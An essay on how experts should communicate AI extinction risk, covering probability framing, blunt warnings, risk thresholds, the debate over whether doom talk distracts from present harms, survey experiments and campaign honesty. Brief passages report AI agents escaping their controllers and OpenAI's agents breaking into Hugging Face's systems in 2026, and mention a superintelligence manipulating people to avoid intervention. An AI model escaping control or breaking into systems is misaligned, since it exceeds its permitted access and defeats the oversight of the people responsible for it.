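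A 1% chance of extinction within ten years can also be described as a 99% chance of no extinction, a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance each year, or 80 million expected deaths. All four descriptions are accurate, but a reader will probably find 80 million expected deaths much more frightening than a 99% chance of no extinction. Freeman suggested a "risk ladder", which places a rare event among more familiar ones, but somebody has to choose the comparisons. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 looks enormous compared with the risk of being killed by lightning, but modest compared with the risk of dying from any cause. A ladder of personal risks also hides the fact that in an extinction everyone would die together.

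Every frame leaves something out, but some are less fair than others because they mislead people. The researcher can give the figure in more than one form, so that the teacher doesn't have to rely on a single one, and can choose comparisons that help with the question she asked. Cruft also advises experts to focus less on seeming impartial and more on being open about their background, their interests and the limits of their expertise. If the teacher knows that the researcher works on AI for a living and is hopeful about it, she can allow for that when she reads "99%".

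### One estimate in three letters

The researcher could put the same 1% estimate to the teacher in any of these ways.

| Version | What the teacher reads | Is it paternalistic if the aim is her own good? |
|---|---|---|
| With reasons and uncertainty | The chance is about 1% over ten years. Some colleagues say more than 10%, others say almost zero, and nobody can test these figures. The researcher's reasons follow, with the best argument for a higher number. | No |
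| With selected evidence | The chance is about 1%, and three respected scientists think it is even lower. | Yes |
| In a frame chosen for its effect | There is a 99% chance that AI will not cause human extinction in the next ten years. | Sometimes |

The letter that gives reasons and describes the uncertainty may well change the teacher's mind, and the researcher may hope it does. It is still not paternalistic, because the teacher can see why others disagree and can reject the researcher's reasons if they seem weak to her.

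The letter with selected evidence is epistemic paternalism if the researcher wants to make the recipient's beliefs more accurate, and ordinary paternalism if the researcher only wants her to sleep better. Every sentence in it is true, but it leaves out the scientists who put the risk above 10%, and she would need to know about them to judge how far to rely on the 1%. It is also sneaky in Brown's sense, because she asked an expert a question and would expect a fair answer. If the researcher wrote it to stop her from campaigning for a slowdown that might delay medical research, the aim would be to protect other people, so the letter would not be paternalistic, though it would mislead her just as much.

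The framed letter is harder to classify. The teacher can work out the 1% from the 99%, so the researcher has not hidden the estimate, and Joshi would probably not call the wording interference. If the letter also gives the 1%, the disagreement and the reasons, "99%" is only a choice of emphasis. If "99%" stands alone because the researcher expects it to soothe her before she thinks about the other 1%, the researcher is trying to bypass her judgement. That is paternalistic on the broader definition, which covers interference with how people decide. The researcher can test the wording by imagining an added sentence that explains why the letter says 99% and not 1%. Adding "I find it helps to see both numbers" would do no harm, but if the true explanation is "I wanted you to stop worrying", including it would probably keep the wording from soothing her.

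## Should experts tell the public outright that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Unlike the AI researcher who writes back to a worried teacher, experts who publicly warn of extinction reach millions of people who did not ask, including some who had never thought about the risk. Some experts believe they owe the public a plain warning. Others regard such warnings as speculation that draws attention away from people AI is already harming. They disagree partly about ethics and partly about how warnings affect people, which researchers have begun to measure.

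### The case for saying it plainly

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won computer science's highest award. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

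The sentence gave no probability and did not explain how AI might kill everyone, so readers had little to check. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 90%, which probably helped it attract so many famous signatories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it is "direct and blunt and honest". It said that many other organisations already build coalitions and make compromises, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but weaken the message in public. MIRI also thinks that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and notice when someone is manipulating them. In another strategy document, it adds that candour can make people willing to discuss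 neglected ideas.

Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners are more likely to take the threat of extinction seriously if an expert treats it as obvious and serious. If the expert mentions it as though believing in it were shameful, he argues, listeners will treat the belief as shameful too.

These reasons combine a claim about honesty with a prediction about persuasion. Someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone, but tells the public only that it needs sensible oversight, is hiding the most important part of what they believe. That would be wrong even if the milder message won more votes. The prediction that bluntness persuades people, however, needs evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that MIRI and its more moderate allies each sincerely hold their position and each also happen to think their own message is better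 public relations, a coincidence that is a reason to distrust both predictions.

The rule that experts should say what they believe does not always favour alarm. Under it, Yudkowsky should say that AI would kill us all, and the teacher's correspondent should say that the chance is about 1%. Soares's advice to treat the threat as obvious is harder to defend, because the threat isn't obvious to many AI researchers. Listeners who rely on the speaker's manner will think experts agree more than they do. A speaker can state a view without embarrassment and still mention that many colleagues reject it.

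Bluntness also gives opponents something definite to attack. Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) that their work will destroy the world, but the three complain that they had no standard argument to answer until the book provided something close to one. A reader can also reject the book's conclusion but accept some of its advice. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, carries an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US military's joint AI centre. He doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction but thinks the book's proposals for global safeguards deserve serious consideration. His reaction may be unusual, since publishers choose which endorsements to print.

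### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before we may ignore it?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives a reason for speaking up that applies even if a catastrophe is unlikely. He argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already follow this principle when they test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts also weigh how bad each error would be, but they accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

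Price suggests using the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so if there are about three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one for every 10 million flights.

Consider a sceptic who is 99.9% sure that the people warning about extinction are wrong. The sceptic still allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are right to worry. Suppose that even if they are, the chance of extinction is only 1%. The overall chance is then at least

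0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

which is 100 times Price's limit. The researcher's own estimate of 1% is 100,000 times the limit. On Price's principle, then, people who think the warnings are almost certainly wrong still can't ignore them.

The comparison with aviation is loose. The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and it is unclear whether the equivalent for AI would be each new system, each year, or the whole attempt to build machines cleverer than we are. A plane crash also kills far fewer people than extinction would. If a typical accident killed 160 people, extinction would kill 50 million times as many, and a limit that fell in proportion to the deaths would be 1 in 500 trillion. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely, and a limit that strict would forbid almost any activity that someone could imagine ending the world.

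Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to outweigh the loss. Price calls the objection reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

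That answers the complaint that the probabilities are tiny, but it doesn't show that they are well founded. A researcher with no idea what the chance is may write 5% because 0% looks arrogant. Price replies that risk managers often have to use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, but they had designed or worked on the shuttle, whereas nobody has yet built the AI people most fear.

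In the magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that if an outcome is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero becomes decisive. That is true, but the warnings don't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing them all comes to 0.008 expected deaths, which is too low to worry about. The objection is stronger against those who also count a vast number of future people.

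Richards and colleagues also compare AI with an asteroid strike, which we know could end our species but is so improbable that governments spend relatively little on preventing it. They accept that some research into unlikely extinctions is worthwhile, so the essay is closer to Price's principle than its title suggests. But they deny that preventing extinction by AI should be among the world's highest priorities, and Price's principle alone isn't enough to establish that it should.

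The principle also doesn't settle whether to halt AI. If advanced AI could prevent a terrible pandemic, stopping it might also cause a catastrophe, and we would have to monitor that possibility too. Price gives experts a good reason to tell the public that a catastrophe is possible and that somebody should be studying it. To claim that catastrophe is coming, or that everyone must stop developing AI, experts need a further argument about how likely catastrophe is and what we would lose by stopping.

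### The charge that doomsday talk distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial against what it called doomsday talk. The extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that portraying AI as all-powerful encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. It also argues that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other people out. The editorial called on governments to consult researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities most exposed to them. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a blog post, wearily quotes that demand and complains that the editorial dismissed the danger without engaging with the arguments.

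The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues make a similar case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she says most people in the technology industry don't have to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job, a loan or parole. She says this makes it easy for them to talk about the distant future, and that they also have money at stake. She adds that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists find high-risk patients.

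Richards and colleagues add that we would see an extinction coming. As long as people mine the metals, build the power stations and make the chips, an intelligent machine would have reason to keep us alive. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate the whole economy or give it control of terrible weapons, and people could intervene at each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get past the later steps, so the best time to intervene is before anyone builds one. People also have to be watching for these steps and willing to act, which is an argument for telling the public what to look for.

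Other critics doubted that the signatories of the 2023 statement meant what they said. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out should shut down their data centres at once. It added that researchers who believed this should stop trying to make existing systems safe and call for their elimination. The argument is awkward for executives, though one who expects rivals to carry on may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Neither demand applies to signatories who feared only more distant systems, and the statement did not specify when the danger would arrive.

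Critics also say that the warnings rest on weak scholarship. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. They ran their search in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where they say most of the debate takes place. Their review suggests that academics have studied the danger badly, but it can't show that the danger is small. They accept that nobody can prove or disprove these predictions.

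Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the *Nature* editorial a few weeks after it appeared. They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and said that present and future harms are connected. If addictive algorithms are feeding a mental health crisis, for example, society will cope worse with every other threat. Jan Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price and Connelly's more serious charge was that *Nature* could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss warnings from leading scientists as "fearmongering", and that such an influential journal was irresponsible to do so. (Both men have held senior posts at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so they had a stake in the answer.)

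They are right that one person can worry about two things at once. This is harder for parliaments and funding bodies, which have limited time and money. Richards and colleagues point out that a rule suited to one danger can make another worse. Restricting who may release AI models openly might prevent an uncontrollable system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

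Swoboda and colleagues examine whether such a trade-off has happened. In their reconstruction, critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of these links. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm more simply. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so readers may want to check the paper's reading of the evidence carefully.

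Both sides use as evidence the same Californian bill, which would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues note that the governor vetoed the bill while signing several on present problems such as deepfakes. The veto shows that fear of catastrophe wasn't enough to make the bill law, but we can't infer from it how legislators would have spent their time if nobody had proposed the bill.

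### What warnings about extinction do to other worries

The most direct test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

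Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. Only the June experiment included all three questions.

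The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, with P values in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
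| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. There was little sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Only one rating for those harms fell in the May experiment, and that rating rose slightly in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

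There could still be a real effect when a result isn't statistically significant, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how large it might be. For the impact of immediate harms in June, an effect of +0.11 with an unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. For their likelihood, the interval is about −0.2 to +0.3. The June data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. If reading these headlines distracts people from immediate harms at all, the effect is probably small.

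We can learn less from the experiments about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. They could also rate every danger highly without choosing between them, whereas a distracted person has to choose and chooses the wrong one. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in their earlier experiments, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

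In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems, which is a fair summary of her results. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings are evidence against the idea that such discussion distracts individuals, but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. These were a large part of what worried Richards and colleagues, so a critic can accept Hoes's results and still fear that governments will spend money on the wrong problem.

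### An audience at Harvard

Headlines are a much milder warning than the talk Soares gave at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, which was based on the book and lasted about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

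Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) didn't change their answer, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it.

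| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, 93% of the attendees surveyed already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in a 2023 poll. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Even so, agreement rose to 96% after the event, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

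The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its co-authors. Some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed that higher numbers were expected, though the answers were anonymous. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either the talk or something else about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses that kind of design with AI experts, who each read one of four passages, including a news article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk.

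The confidence ratings are more troubling. People became surer of their estimates, and those who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares regard this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could equally be that an hour with a persuasive speaker sways people who don't yet know the best counterarguments. The self-described experts, who presumably knew some of them, did not become more confident, though there were only ten experts. Asking the newcomers again after they had heard an equally good sceptic would help to separate these explanations.

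### Does fear without a remedy paralyse people?

Even a warning that people believe may achieve little if they can't do anything about the danger. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in public health, through research on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to make people protect themselves. According to one influential theory, people who feel threatened consider whether they can take any effective action. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

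A small experiment by Howard Leventhal and colleagues (1965) shows why a practical step matters. They gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. About 3% of the students got an injection when the booklet only urged them to, compared with about 28% when it also included a map showing the campus health centre and asked them to plan when they would go. Making the booklet more frightening had no clear effect on how many went.

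Later reviews disagree about whether fear works without helping people respond to the threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and they worked better when they told people what to do. The review found no circumstances in which they backfired. But *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) looked only at the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and found that threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. It is safer to conclude that frightening people without offering a remedy often fails to change their behaviour than that it usually paralyses them.

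Nearly all this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves, for example by getting an injection or giving up smoking. Nothing the teacher does alone will measurably lower her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. She can sign a petition or write to her representative, but she may reasonably doubt that either will help, and she has even less influence over an international treaty. This may be one reason Trippenbach and colleagues found existential risk the weakest of the themes they tested on 1,063 people. An expert who wants to frighten her into action should at least be able to name something worth doing.

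Officials are in a different position, because they can pass laws and fund research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had such people partly in mind in 2017 and 2018, when it studied how to talk about biological events, such as an engineered pandemic, that could harm the whole human species. The center's *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases* describes the study's two stages. The researchers first investigated what influential people in science and policy believed about these dangers, so that advocates could describe them in terms their audience would find meaningful. They then looked at earlier warnings of possible global catastrophes to learn how these had won attention without shutting down the conversation. Historical cases can suggest good practice, but they can't show which part of a warning made it work. If the fear-appeal research carries over to AI,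 a blunt warning is more likely to be useful to a minister than to the teacher, unless the teacher also hears how she could influence the minister.

### Correcting people towards more concern

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), the American risk researcher Seth Baum argued that false claims about superintelligence, including unfounded dismissals of its dangers, could lead AI developers, or people who influence them, to make disastrous decisions. He borrowed many of his remedies from research on climate change misinformation. Because false beliefs are hard to correct, he thought it better to stop them spreading, for example by educating prominent commentators and warning audiences in advance about misleading arguments.

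Price wants something similar on a smaller scale. Scientists and journalists who confuse correlation with causation are soon told that "correlation is not causation", and he hopes people will use "big bang, low bar" in the same way to correct commentators who dismiss a catastrophe merely because it seems unlikely.

Baum's proposal is easiest to defend for claims that anyone can check. Some leading AI scientists fear extinction, but not all of them expect it. An expert should correct anyone who says that none fear it or that all expect it, although the first correction will make people worry more and the second less. "Superintelligence is a fairy tale", by contrast, is a forecast that some computer scientists sincerely hold. Someone who thinks it is wrong can argue against it, but calling it misinformation treats an open dispute as settled. The same applies to calling *If Anyone Builds It,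 Everyone Dies* misinformation.

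## Is it honest to campaign on nearer harms in order to reduce a catastrophic risk?

An expert who fears an AI catastrophe may conclude that a blunt warning, though true, won't move anyone to act, and talk about nearer harms instead. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues proposed a strategy of this kind to people who want governments to regulate AI. Campaigners would lead with AI's effects on jobs and children, which already worry people, to create demand for rules that would also make a catastrophe less likely. A teacher, for example, would get a leaflet about chatbots and her pupils that might not mention extinction.

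They argue that politicians have to respond to issues that voters rank highly. When voters rank an issue low, officials and lobbyists mostly settle it, and the technology industry lobbies hard. Warnings of extinction had not moved AI up voters' rankings by 2025. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after many famous scientists signed the 2023 statement. Searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, when the media covered the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

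Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about such deaths will lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then build on these rules to deal with larger dangers. Their model is environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting programme. They do not claim that AI will follow the same course, and they warn that the pressure could fade once companies put age limits on chatbots.

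### Why might people ignore warnings of extinction?

The strategy is based on three psychological explanations for the public's inaction. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they dismiss the message. This explanation has the weakest support. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings and could not. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed became more worried after spending an hour hearing that everyone might die, though people who avoid the subject were unlikely to attend. The explanation also fits badly with the rest of the strategy, since a story about a teenager's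 suicide also reminds people of death.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and most people guess far too low. Psychologists have found this error repeatedly, even among educated people who know about it. It could well make rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. But AI would threaten jobs through the same growth, so the error can't explain why people respond to warnings about jobs and ignore warnings about extinction.

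The remaining explanation is that people have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover. The research behind it is sound but mostly concerns memory, showing that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Such a connection plausibly also makes them care and act more, but that is a further step. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed attitudes to nuclear war. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, people can respond to a threat to everyone once something like it has happened, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents did escape their controllers on a small scale.

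### Ranking eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

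Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People have to pick a best and a worst message, whereas on an ordinary rating scale many would mark everything as very important. In the invented example below, 100 people see the same four messages. The simplest score for a message is the share of those people who picked it as best minus the share who picked it as worst.

| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
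|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 55 | −0.45 |

These scores always add up to zero because each answer adds a point to one message and subtracts a point from another. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all of them are excellent. If the same 100 people had found every message twice as alarming, the scores would have been the same.

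In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and the three of them varied least in score, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six, contrary to the abstract's claim that it came last "across all demographics".

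A survey by Anthropic also fits this order. In it, 64% of Americans worried that AI would displace jobs, the top fear among both Democrats and Republicans, and people mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The middling score for weapons matters to the strategy, because a weapon of mass destruction built with AI's help would be a catastrophe. The public may be more willing to hear about catastrophes when a human is the villain.

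These respondents found other warnings more compelling than warnings about extinction, but the survey can't show that extinction warnings fail. The researchers did not measure whether any message changed people's beliefs or led them to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a politician. They also did not test whether worrying about jobs or children leads people to support rules against catastrophe, which the whole strategy depends on. Their focus groups cast some doubt on the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

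An average can also mislead someone trying to start a movement, which needs a small number of very committed people. In the invented example, ten people picked extinction as the best message and 40 picked jobs. If five of the ten wrote to their representative and only two of the 40 did, the message with the lowest score would have produced the most letters.

The authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. One is at the campaign agency Blue State, and another is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In a press release, Seismic described AI as an issue "about to break into the mainstream". The ranking may still be right, but other researchers should repeat the test before campaigners rely on it.

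### Has the public mobilised since?

In the year after the paper appeared, more people protested about extinction, but the crowds stayed small. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that about 400 people marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, with concerns including rents, job cuts, environmental harm and existential risk. The public did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same organiser, now calling for a treaty between the United States and China, drew about 150 people in the city on 14 November, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), which also reports that rallies were announced in about 20 cities worldwide. In London, where several marchers spoke of extinction, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of protesters in November,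 after more than 300 in February.

Public opinion moved faster than the protests. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the election analyst David Shor as finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. Trippenbach and colleagues were right that the risk of extinction had not produced a mass movement, and a year later it still hadn't. But they also held that politicians would not act until the public pushed them. According to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*,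 which is hostile to advocates of a slowdown, a congressman introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the companies disclosed the break-in. He didn't wait for a campaign about jobs, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

The break-in also changed how people responded to warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI risk. The first version began with present problems, then cited the heads of AI companies to show that a catastrophe was possible. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version instead described the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and both groups took the danger much more seriously.

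Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and focus groups are too small to represent the public. Still, the result suggests that people in 2025 may have resisted warnings about loss of control because nobody could point to an example. A campaign that avoids the subject now may be trying to avoid resistance that has since weakened.

### When a true story gives a false impression

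The strategy's most troubling passage concerns the availability heuristic, which Sunstein blames for much misplaced fear. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that Adam Raine's death leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend telling vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI a more important issue to voters.

Every fact in the leaflet could be true, and the teacher reading it would still form a false belief, as the writer expected and wanted. She might then spend the little time she has for her pupils' welfare on chatbots and overlook something that harms far more of them, such as bullying.

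Campaigners can easily avoid implying that a harm is common, because the argument for a rule seldom depends on that. Investigators look into a single plane crash because it was terrible and somebody might have prevented it. A leaflet could describe one death, explain what the company could have done differently, and add that nobody knows how often this happens. It could also report that, according to EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, at least seven families had sued OpenAI by March 2026 over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. Readers could still support a rule knowing that this number is small.

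### Three tests of an honest campaign

Leaving aside how it uses stories, a campaign on nearer harms is honest if the people running it believe what they say, if it would still work if the public knew its purpose, and if the policies it seeks would help with the harms it names.

Many people who fear extinction also want to prevent harm to children, so they can campaign on it sincerely. Sincerity is harder to establish for warnings about jobs. The AI experts in Pew's 2025 study were much less worried about job losses than the public was, and an expert who shares their view would be lying if she told the teacher that AI will leave her pupils without work. Campaigners must also believe what their message implies. A leaflet headed "Why we are worried about AI" that lists only chatbots and redundancies implies that these are the writers' main worries. If their main worry is extinction, the heading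 misleads readers even though the writers believe every item on the list.

A campaign can lose support when people discover that it hid its purpose, as happened to one backed by OpenAI in 2026. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse a set of policies without telling them that OpenAI was behind it. At least two withdrew when they found out. The policies had not changed, but the organisations now had reason to doubt that they were designed for children.

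Campaigners for AI safety face similar accusations. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* claims that Irreplaceable, a supposedly grassroots student campaign, came out of the Center for AI Safety and does not disclose its donors. This account needs checking, because Protos is hostile to effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and counts AI among its priorities. But campaigners should assume that critics will look into who backs them. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses organisations tied to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

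Trippenbach and colleagues are more open than either group because they published their strategy. The teacher is unlikely to come across it, though, so the campaign has to tell her in the leaflet itself. It could write, "We also fear that people could lose control of AI. You may not share that fear, but we think these rules would help with both." A campaign that would collapse once people read this depends on their not knowing it, but the disclosure may lose little support. In Engagious' first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

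The strategy does worst on the last test because its most popular theme is the one that least fits its policies. The table compares two other measures with those that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

| Measure | Would it protect children from chatbots? | Would it protect jobs? | Would it reduce the risk of losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, and audits | Yes, if testers look for harm to young users | No | Yes, if testers look for dangerous abilities |
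| Liability | Yes, because companies would pay for harm | Hardly | Partly, but nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Age limits on chatbots | Partly | No | No |
| Slower development | Partly, since existing chatbots would remain | Yes, for a time | Yes, if researchers use the time well |

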